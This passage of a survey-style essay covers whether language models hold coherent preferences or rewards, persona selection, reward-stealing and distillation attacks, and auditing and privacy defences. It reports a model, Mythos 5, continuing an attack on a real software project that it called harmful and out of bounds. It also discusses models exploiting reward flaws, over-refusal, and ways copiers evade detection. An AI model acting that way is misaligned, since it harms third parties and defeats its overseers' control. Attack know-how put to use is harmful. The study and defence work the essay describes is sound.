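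A scale can also be statistically wrong and still useful. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. On average, a single ranking correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had not used to fit it. A test with thousands of repeated answers can detect departures from a ranking even when they make little difference to most predictions.

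The departures matter more when someone needs to know how strong a preference is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own. But it suggests that a model's stated numbers may not give reliable exchange rates between helpfulness and harm.

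### Whether the preferences affect anything else

An agent with a utility function should try harder when something it values is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from. The table also gives the results for other changes to the prompt, with ties excluded.

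| Prompt compared | Alternative | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Pleas for effort did improve it, so the test could detect an effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences have any incentive value for the model.

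This is evidence against a utility function over states of the world that drives all of a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence against a learned reward for replies. RLHF scores the essay, so a model that had learned to maximise that score would write its best essay whichever charity the sponsor supported. A safety reward might explain the last row if training had discouraged helping harmful causes. A simpler explanation is that mentioning harm triggers caution, which makes the writing worse. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

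In some settings, models' measured preferences do predict their behaviour. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' donation advice and refusals matched these preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Gilg and colleagues' direction for task preferences, described in the previous section, also affected refusals. Choices and refusals may share a cause without either depending on a score that covers everything a model does.

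### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

Another approach is to specify in advance what a language model might value and estimate how much weight it gives to each value. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model of politeness from cognitive science. In its scenario, a speaker thinks someone's cake deserves one star out of five and must say something about it. The speaker could be informative by saying "terrible" or kind by saying "amazing", but people who want to be both tend to say something indirect like "not amazing".

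In the formula, $s$ is the speaker's real opinion and $u$ is one of eight possible remarks:

$$P(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)]\big)$$

The three utilities measure how well the remark conveys the opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a chosen balance of honesty and kindness. The weights $\omega$ set how much each utility counts, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Murthy and colleagues collected language models' answers and inferred the weights from them. This is a form of IRL in which the researchers supply most of the reward's structure.

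The weights the models placed on honesty and kindness depended heavily on instructions. When the prompt told a model to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, its weights shifted in the expected direction, and further than people's do with the same instructions. This doesn't rule out a learned reward, because a reward can depend on the prompt. But these models had no fixed trade-off between honesty and kindness to recover.

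Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs, combining two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most during the first quarter of training. The feedback had some influence, as training on a dataset that stresses harmlessness produced more weight on the listener's feelings than training on one designed for truthfulness and following instructions. But the weights still differed between the two base models, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback. Recovering these weights from a finished model would therefore reveal more about its base model than about what its trainers had rewarded.

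On new data, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline. The method also can't identify a value that the researchers did not include. If a model chose "not amazing" because that phrase is common in reviews, the formula would still attribute the choice to a mixture of honesty, kindness and presentation.

### When the written principles conflict

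Developers' written specifications leave many such trade-offs open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between two values. It found that some principles directly contradicted each other and some were too vague to determine which response was better. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. *Mind the Gap*, summarising the work, notes that models trained against the same specification also behaved inconsistently, sometimes refusing requests they should have answered.

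A user might ask for blunt criticism of a suicide note they have written for a character in a play. One principle in the model's specification might favour respecting the user's creative aims, and another might favour care for people who may be at risk. If the specification doesn't rank the two principles, it is compatible with several rewards, and the people who compare the responses or write the scoring rules have to choose between them. A reward recovered from the model would include their choices, along with the base model's tendencies in cases that nobody had considered.

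Two models could each follow a stable reward and still resolve the conflict over the play differently, so disagreement between models does not show that any one of them is inconsistent. The scenarios do show that the written specification cannot substitute for the reward, because an auditor who confirms that a model follows the specification's clear rules still does not know how the model will rank the remaining cases.

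### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

If a model's safety behaviour came from a single evaluation of harm, that evaluation should affect both the model's statements about an action and whether it takes that action. The UK AI Security Institute compared the two after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped to ask it about the attack.

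As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

A single evaluation could still explain both the model's judgement and its action if harm is only one part of that evaluation. If a reward gave −2 for harming someone and +5 for completing the task, a model could truthfully call the attack harmful and still prefer it. But Mythos 5 also said that the attack was outside the limits of its task, so the reward for finishing would have to outweigh both the harm and the breach of those limits. Another possible explanation is that the question and the task are different prompts with different rewards. A function of prompt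 and response can always fit that, but then no single evaluation of the attack governs both judgement and action.

The difference may instead lie in the model's beliefs. During the task, Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that its target was simulated, and a model that believed this could have the same values in both settings. In many of the attacks, however, the models wrote nothing about harm to real people. The simplest explanation is that a direct question prompts them to consider harm, whereas a long technical task often doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training.

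The recovered reward therefore depends on the source of the data. A reward fitted to Mythos 5's answers about harm would have predicted that the model would stop, whereas one fitted to its actions would have predicted that it would continue, and could have missed that it was able to recognise the harm.

### Training as the selection of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) offers another account of safety behaviour, which does not assume that the model has an internal score. During pretraining, a language model learns to write like many different people and fictional characters, because predicting text requires it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. According to the forum version of the paper, the network is best thought of as an actor or author who can produce many characters. On this view, the model refuses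 a request to help with a murder because that is how the Assistant would respond.

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. Under the *persona selection model*, this happens because insecure code fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, so training on it shifts which character the model plays. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) reports that the wider misbehaviour disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This fits the explanation, since a helpful character would also write insecure code for someone who wants an example.

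DeepLearning.AI's *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* reports that keeping two open models' activations close to their internal representation of the assistant reduced harmful answers, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. This shows that the representation affects safety. It could encode which character the model is playing, but a representation of how helpful and harmless a reply is would have a similar effect.

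In *AuditBench*, half of the models learned a hidden behaviour from documents about the character PRISM-4, without seeing PRISM-4 demonstrate it in conversation at that stage. These models then showed the behaviour when told that they were PRISM-4. *AuditBench* was not designed to test the persona account, but this result matches its description of a model learning what a character does and then acting accordingly. Later training against confessions did include demonstrations, so the final models are less clear evidence than those at the intermediate stage.

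Selecting a character and optimising a reward are not necessarily rivals, as the Bayesian view of RLHF makes clear. If the base model plays character $c$ with probability $P(c)$, ideal training on a prompt changes that probability to

$$P_{\text{new}}(c\mid x)\propto P(c\mid x)\sum_y \text{base}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a harmful request is equally likely to bring out a careful character, who refuses 90% of the time, and a reckless one, who refuses 10% of the time. In the theory section's worked example, the reward factor favoured refusing over complying by 14 to 1. The sum is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 1 = 12.7 for the careful character and 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.3 for the reckless one, so training on the reward makes the careful character 5.5 times as likely as the reckless one.

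The two descriptions make different predictions for prompts that the reward did not cover. Suppose someone asks the model what to do with a wallet they have found. The careful character recommends returning it 95% of the time and the reckless one 50% of the time. If the new odds between the two characters carry over to this prompt, the model will recommend returning the wallet about 88% of the time, up from about 73%. The formula for KL-penalised training predicts no change, because every reply to this prompt gets the same reward. Real networks do generalise beyond their training prompts, and the persona account predicts the direction of that generalisation.

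### Predictions that could separate the two accounts

A flexible enough reward could be made to fit either result after the fact, so a fair comparison needs a specific version of each account, stated in advance. The table compares a learned score that applies the same standards in every role with a character selected from those in the base model.

| Test | Training instilled a score | Training selected a character |
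|---|---|---|
| Train on harmful code, with and without a request for it | Similar effects, if the score depends on the code | Wider misbehaviour only without the request |
| Ask the model to play a villain | Harmful help still ranks low | Preferences change with the role |
| Give different base models the same feedback | Preferences become alike | Differences between the base models persist |
| Reveal a new flaw in the training reward | The model exploits it | The model exploits it only if that suits the character |

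The results so far mostly favour the character account. Training on insecure code generalises differently when the prompts ask for insecure code. Telling Gemma to be evil reversed how harmful and harmless replies ranked on Gilg and colleagues' probe. In Murthy and colleagues' experiment, differences between the base models persisted after training on the same feedback.

None of these results is decisive. A reward that depends on what the user wanted would also treat requested and unrequested code differently. Gilg and colleagues' probe may not measure a safety reward. Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the feedback, and longer training might have brought the models closer together. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found that model families prioritise values differently even when they have similar training objectives. This fits the character account, but undisclosed differences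 in their rewards could equally explain it.

The most direct test would be to tell a model about a new flaw in the reward and see whether it exploits the flaw, since only a model that pursued the reward would have a general reason to do so. But if the model learned about the flaw from documents saying that AI assistants exploit such flaws, it might be acting as those documents describe, as the *AuditBench* models did. A better test would present the flaw neutrally, for example in a table of scores, and check whether the model's replies moved towards whatever scored well.

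The answer may also change as training changes. The LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how far models will remain like characters as companies scale up reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if a different kind of agency emerged. Most of the evidence that models behave like characters comes from conversations and short fine-tuning runs. Long reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as finding security flaws, gives a model far more practice at getting a high score, so researchers should look there first for behaviour that no familiar character explains.

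## What a recoverable reward means for defending aligned models

A recovered reward can be useful even if it matches nothing inside the model. If it predicts which replies a model is more likely to give, a developer can use it to find and repair faults, as Beigi and colleagues did with their overcautious assistant. An outsider could use the same estimate to look for weaknesses. The risk depends on how much outsiders can learn with the access they have, and on whether the model's defences would still work after they learned it.

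### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What it reveals in principle | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base and aligned models | The implied reward of any response, up to a constant for each prompt, and every change inside the network | How far the implied reward differs from the training reward |
| Weights of the aligned model only | Its hidden states and the probability of any response | Which of its habits came from safety training |
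| Output probabilities | The probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | The other probabilities, the hidden states and the base model |
| Text only | Roughly how often the model gives each common reply | Exact probabilities, rare replies, the hidden states and the base model |

Auditors gain most from having the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base, because they can then look directly for what changed. This is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens and uses the differences to work out what the fine-tuning was for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies model diffing to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, in cases where the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the training data. Some earlier methods compare weights and others compare activations,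 but they were tested on different problems and scored in different ways, so the published results don't show which kind works better.

Someone who has only the aligned model's weights can compute its output probabilities exactly but has to guess what the model was like before alignment. The weights may still contain direct evidence of what the developers taught it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models can reproduce examples from their later training, some of them word for word. The study used models whose developers publish their training data, so that the matches could be checked. A leaked example shows a reply that the developers wanted, but not how much they valued it compared with other replies.

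Companies that sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API) can decide how much to return with each reply. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), this ranges from text alone to a score for every possible token, and a common limit is the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out what such a limit leaves unknown. If the visible tokens have a total probability of 0.85, the remaining 0.15 could be divided among the hidden tokens in many ways, as long as no hidden token is more likely than the least likely visible one. More data at other positions doesn't remove this ambiguity unless an observer can exploit some relation between the positions. Knowing the base model can narrow it, but only if we assume that fine-tuning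 didn't raise any hidden token's score by more than a set amount. Heavy fine-tuning broke that assumption in their experiments.

The API lists only a model's 20 most likely openings, so an auditor can only bound some implied rewards. Suppose the base model opens its reply to the flatmate question with "Sure" 20% of the time. "Sure" isn't among the openings listed for the aligned model, and the least likely of those has a probability of 0.0001. Training must then have made "Sure" at least 2,000 times rarer, but the auditor can't tell whether the true figure is 2,000 or a million.

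An auditor who sees only the model's text has to estimate how likely a reply is by counting how often it appears. A reply that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. This is a serious gap in a safety audit, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will give such a reply often.

### Copying a model and learning its reward

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require estimating a reward. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and competitors can use it to copy a model's abilities without permission.

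Copying a model's skills also takes different information from learning its implied reward. Nie and colleagues trained small models to copy another model's mathematical ability. Training on its written solutions passed on most of the skill. A copy could also very closely match the original's next-token probabilities yet gain much less skill. Since the implied reward is calculated from those probabilities, a model that solves the same problems as the original may have quite a different implied reward. Withholding probabilities should therefore do more to hide the implied reward than to protect skills, although Nie and colleagues did not test safety behaviour.

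A useful reward doesn't always require probabilities. The reward that Wiliński and colleagues learned from written demonstrations was good enough to choose the best of several replies, and they also used their method to train one model to adapt its replies to different audiences. A simpler way to get a reward is to ask a model to grade replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had given Claude grading tasks that made it function as a reward model. Such a reward reflects Claude's judgements of other text, which may differ from how Claude behaves. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Mythos 5 judged an attack to be harmful and carried it out anyway.

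Neither a copy of a model nor an estimate of its reward is harmful in itself. Anthropic's main safety worry about unauthorised copies is that they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A copier can create this danger by copying the model's abilities without its safety behaviour, and so doesn't need to learn the safety reward. A reward estimate describes the safety behaviour, but someone would have to take a further step to use it against the model. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026), Qian and colleagues report that a reward estimated from one aligned model's outputs could be used against that model and others.

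### Why an estimate might carry over to other models

An estimate from one model may work on others even if safety training has not given them all the same reward. It might only be detecting the wording of refusals, which is similar across models. The Llama and Gemma chat models that Qi and colleagues tested both opened nearly every refusal with a stock phrase. A detector fitted to Llama's refusals would probably recognise many of Gemma's, even if the two companies had trained their models on completely different rewards.

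The table shows how a reward for safe and helpful behaviour would differ from a detector of refusal wording.

| Reply | Safety and helpfulness reward | Wording detector |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", to the flatmate question | High | High |
| Advice on settling the dispute, with no apology, to the flatmate question | High | Low |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", to the laptop question | Low | High |
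| The command that stops the frozen process, to the laptop question | High | Low |

The two scores agree only on the stock refusal to the flatmate question. An experiment that compares stock refusals with harmful answers would therefore get the same result from either score. To distinguish the scores, researchers would need refusals in unusual words and refusals of harmless requests.

They would also have to take care over how the replies are generated. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models learn bad values, generated the two replies in each pair separately, because a model that writes both together may give them contrasting styles, and a reward model could learn the style instead of the content. It also tested on 799 pairs written by a different model, in case the first had a recognisable style. An estimated safety reward that still worked with both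 precautions in place would be much better evidence of a shared judgement about harm.

Models may also share a reward simply because their developers used the same materials. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe whose RLHF stage takes its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a downloadable reward model, and its prompts from the public HH-RLHF collection. Two assistants trained this way would have the same training reward, so if an estimate of it carried over from one to the other, we would learn little about assistants from companies that train on their own data.

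Requests on which companies disagree would make a good test of whether their models share a reward. Meta trained Llama 2 to decline a brutal roast, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec generally allows one. If a reward estimated from one company's model predicted the other model's replies to questions about murder but not to requests for a roast, the two models would share at most part of a reward.

The choice of defence depends on why the estimated reward transfers between models. If the estimate depends on stock phrases, training a model to refuse in more varied ways should make the estimate less useful for attacking that model. If it reflects a judgement about harm that many models share, varying the phrases won't help much. Until someone tests these explanations, transfer is a reason for developers to check their own models, but it is weak evidence for a universal safety reward.

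### Limiting what outsiders can collect

A company can make a reward harder to estimate by returning fewer probabilities, or none. Once someone has a good estimate, withholding probabilities no longer protects the reward, although it may still make some kinds of copying harder. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that withholding probabilities is a poor defence against copying on its own, since a model can still learn most of the skill from the text.

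Another option is to return slightly wrong scores to users suspected of copying. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defence of this type, notes that in earlier versions the same amount of distortion harms some copies much more than others, depending on the design of the model. Engineers therefore have to set the strength by hand for each model, which becomes unmanageable for a company with hundreds of variants. Distorted scores also mislead any honest researcher whom the company mistakes for a copier.

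Companies can also look for copying in their traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A single copying prompt can look ordinary, but a campaign is recognisable because coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic built classifiers to recognise such patterns, tightened its checks on the types of account that copiers most often abused, and began sharing technical details with other companies and the authorities.

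By October, Anthropic had early evidence that its defenses had cut harvested data by around 90% to 99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes much of this reduction to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The figure is therefore less relevant to a safety reward, which someone could try to estimate from final replies.

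Detection produces false alarms too. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% and says Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Even a rate this low can affect many innocent users. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier and the system catches 95% of those. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 95 and could wrongly flag up to 1,000. A company would do better to combine evidence from many requests before banning anyone.

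A more basic weakness of monitoring accounts is that a copier can replace a banned one. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with copying mixed in among unrelated requests. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that campaigns spread their requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. The agencies recommend that companies compare what they see, watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and subtly alter the replies they give to suspected copiers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that these measures don't stop copiers from buying conversations that other people have had with a model, which leaves the company with no suspicious account to ban.

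If copying succeeds anyway, a hidden signature may help to prove it. *How to catch a distilled model* describes a small experiment in which researchers adjusted a 7-billion-parameter model so that certain internal neurons slightly changed the probabilities of chosen words. A smaller model trained on its output probabilities picked up the pattern clearly enough for the researchers to identify the source. The evidence was weaker when the smaller model learned from text alone, and it fell short of the researchers' own threshold. They acknowledge that a signature can identify a copy's source but can't prevent the copying.

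Account monitoring and copying detection still work if the reward is known, because they depend on how people use the service. They are less well suited to stopping someone from estimating the reward. Beigi and colleagues' experiments used fewer responses from the aligned model than the smallest campaign Anthropic described, which involved over 150,000 exchanges. A system tuned to detect very large volumes could easily miss an experiment as small as theirs.

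### Defences that work in the open

In some models, safety training mainly changed the first few words of a reply, and developers have tried to extend the change beyond those words. The clearest recent evidence of a broader change comes from Sun and colleagues, whose training changed both the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts and greatly raised the share of reasoning that passed a safety benchmark.

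*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) explores a different approach, using distillation to transfer safety from a model that learned it during pretraining to other models. Because safety learned in pretraining would already be part of the base model, comparing the base and aligned models could show almost no implied reward for refusing, even if both were safe.

Training of this kind doesn't depend on keeping the reward secret. Publishing the reward wouldn't change the model's weights, and therefore wouldn't change its probability of giving a harmful reply. It could still help someone find the requests on which training had worked badly, so a developer would want to find them first. One drawback of training that changes a whole response instead of a few opening words is that it spreads the difference between the base and aligned models over many more tokens, which may give outsiders more to measure.

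A classifier separate from the assistant provides a second check. It screens the request, the reply or both, and can block the exchange even if the assistant complies. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which gives some reason to think a classifier that detects harm could catch requests that the assistant fails to refuse.

A classifier adds more protection when its mistakes differ from the assistant's. Suppose an assistant wrongly helps with one harmful request in 100, and a classifier misses one in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on only one request in 2,000. If the classifier misses every request that the assistant gets wrong, both fail on one in 100, and the classifier adds no protection. Training both on the same labelled examples could cause this overlap.

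A classifier whose criteria differ from the assistant's reward should still work if that reward leaks, because knowing the reward doesn't reveal the criteria. The evidence on how well deployed classifiers work is harder to interpret. 杨 reports that Anthropic describes its protections against distillation as roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. This compares two of Anthropic's own systems but doesn't show how often either one fails.

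All of these defences are weaker for open models. A person who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and no company monitors their account. They can also retrain the model without knowing its reward. Deeper safety training is the only one of these defences that comes with the weights, and retraining may undo it.

### What the KL penalty keeps private

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that KL-penalised training can satisfy differential privacy without added noise. Differential privacy is a standard mathematical guarantee that limits what can be inferred about any single record in the training data, so the result does not show that RLHF hides the reward learned from the data as a whole.

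Differential privacy limits how much one entry in a dataset can affect what an observer sees. In RLHF, each entry contains a prompt, two replies and a label recording which reply a person preferred. Zhang, Shi and colleagues treat the prompts and replies as public and protect only the label. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one label. Training satisfies $\epsilon$-label differential privacy if, for every possible response $y$,

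$$P(y\mid D)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(y\mid D')$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the response is almost equally likely whichever way the person voted, so it reveals very little about the vote. A weaker version of the guarantee can fail with a small probability $\delta$.

The guarantee follows from the formula for the aligned model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that changing one label changes the learned reward of any response by at most $\Delta$. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ then changes by at most a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The sum $Z(x)$ that rescales the probabilities also changes by at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the worst case the two effects combine, which gives

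$$\epsilon=\frac{2\Delta}{\beta}$$

If β is 0.1 and a single label can shift the reward by 0.001, $\epsilon$ is 0.02. A response with a 50% probability under one version of the label would have at most about a 51% probability under the other. A stronger KL penalty gives more privacy because it makes the model less sensitive to the reward.

To find out how much one label can shift the reward, Zhang, Shi and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the $n$ comparisons cover all of the features well. They obtained

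$$\epsilon=\frac{(2+2e^{2B})\,k\,d}{n\,\beta}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights and $k$ is larger when the data cover some features poorly. More comparisons therefore mean more privacy for each of them. But the numbers needed are large. Take $B=1$, $k=1$, β = 0.1 and 4,096 features, a typical size for the hidden representation of an 8-billion-parameter model. With 100,000 comparisons, $\epsilon$ is about 6.9, so the guarantee would allow one label to change a response's probability by a factor of more than 900. Bringing $\epsilon$ down to 0.1 would take almost 7 million comparisons. The real influence of one label may be far smaller, since this is a worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

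The guarantee also covers only one sampled response, and it weakens as an observer collects more. In the example where $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the simplest bound for 1,000 responses is 20, which is useless. A tighter calculation, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, lowers the bound to about 3.7, which still allows a factor of about 40. The proof also assumes exact optimisation, but Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that a policy close enough to the optimum keeps a slightly weaker guarantee.

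The training reward has no such protection. If 80,000 of 100,000 labels favour refusing a harmful request, changing one of them makes almost no difference, so each label is private. The overall preference for refusing therefore also remains, and anyone who samples enough responses can see it.

Adding noise to the labels doesn't hide the reward either. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies training in which each label is randomised before anyone sees it. Suppose a program keeps each person's true answer 73% of the time and reverses it otherwise. If 80% of people prefer refusal, about 64% of the recorded labels will favour it. A researcher who knows the reversal rate can recover the 80% figure, but can't tell for certain from a recorded label what that person chose.

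Methods that add noise can protect the whole trained model, so sampling more responses doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) found that a private form of DPO is practical for production-scale models and can perform about as well as ordinary DPO. It protects individual records, so a person who contributed hundreds of comparisons gets weaker protection than someone who contributed one. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) observes that much recent work protects only the label. That would not be enough if the prompt were a user's question about their own illness. Private training is worth using to protect people's data, but a company that wants to hide its safety reward needs a different method.

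### Secrecy and outside audit

The best argument for keeping the reward secret is that secrecy hides its mistakes. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes its constitution, so anyone can read what the companies want their models to do. These documents don't show where a reward model gave a high score to a harmful reply, or exactly how training weighed helpfulness against harm. Someone with the reward could search it for such errors. Keeping the base model private also makes estimates of the reward less reliable, since using the wrong base can reverse the ranking of refusal and compliance. If a company runs the model on its own servers, even delaying recovery of the reward is valuable, because the company can correct errors and update the model in the meantime.

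With open weights, a delay is worth much less, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A developer who releases a model has to assume that people will study it for years with methods that don't exist yet. The base model is often public too, as it was for the Llama and Gemma versions that Qi and colleagues compared. For *Rufus-Air*, the reward model is also public. The safety of such models can't depend on the reward staying secret.

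Secrecy also hides a reward's mistakes from outside auditors, who could otherwise report them. Restricting output probabilities, for example, makes it harder to check whether a company has changed a model since outsiders assessed it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities of the likeliest tokens over time. This could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on text.

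Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, or access points to models, from 10 providers for more than four months. At one provider, Chutes, they found 11 likely changes across 71 endpoints. The test doesn't show what changed or whether the model became less safe, but an auditor can use it to decide when to examine the model again. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned the probabilities the test needs. If companies stopped providing these probabilities to make rewards harder to estimate, auditors would have to return to the more expensive methods.

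Hidden safeguards create a related difficulty. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that users of Claude Fable 5 would see when the company intervened over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, but would not see certain other interventions. These could alter the prompt or the model's activations, or use a lightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor whose requests were among those affected would be measuring the intervention along with the model, and could not separate the two. The same is true of an auditor who receives altered replies because a company has mistaken them for someone trying to copy the model.

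A company can avoid some of this conflict by giving both sets of weights to selected auditors but not to the public. The auditors could then calculate the implied rewards directly and look for mistakes. However, the company would be choosing its own auditors, and other researchers could not check their conclusions.

Narrower public access might be enough for detecting changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues' test needs only one fixed, harmless prompt and one token of output. A company could return probabilities only for that prompt, which would reveal very little about how the model treats harmful requests. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to answer that prompt with the same model it uses for all the others.
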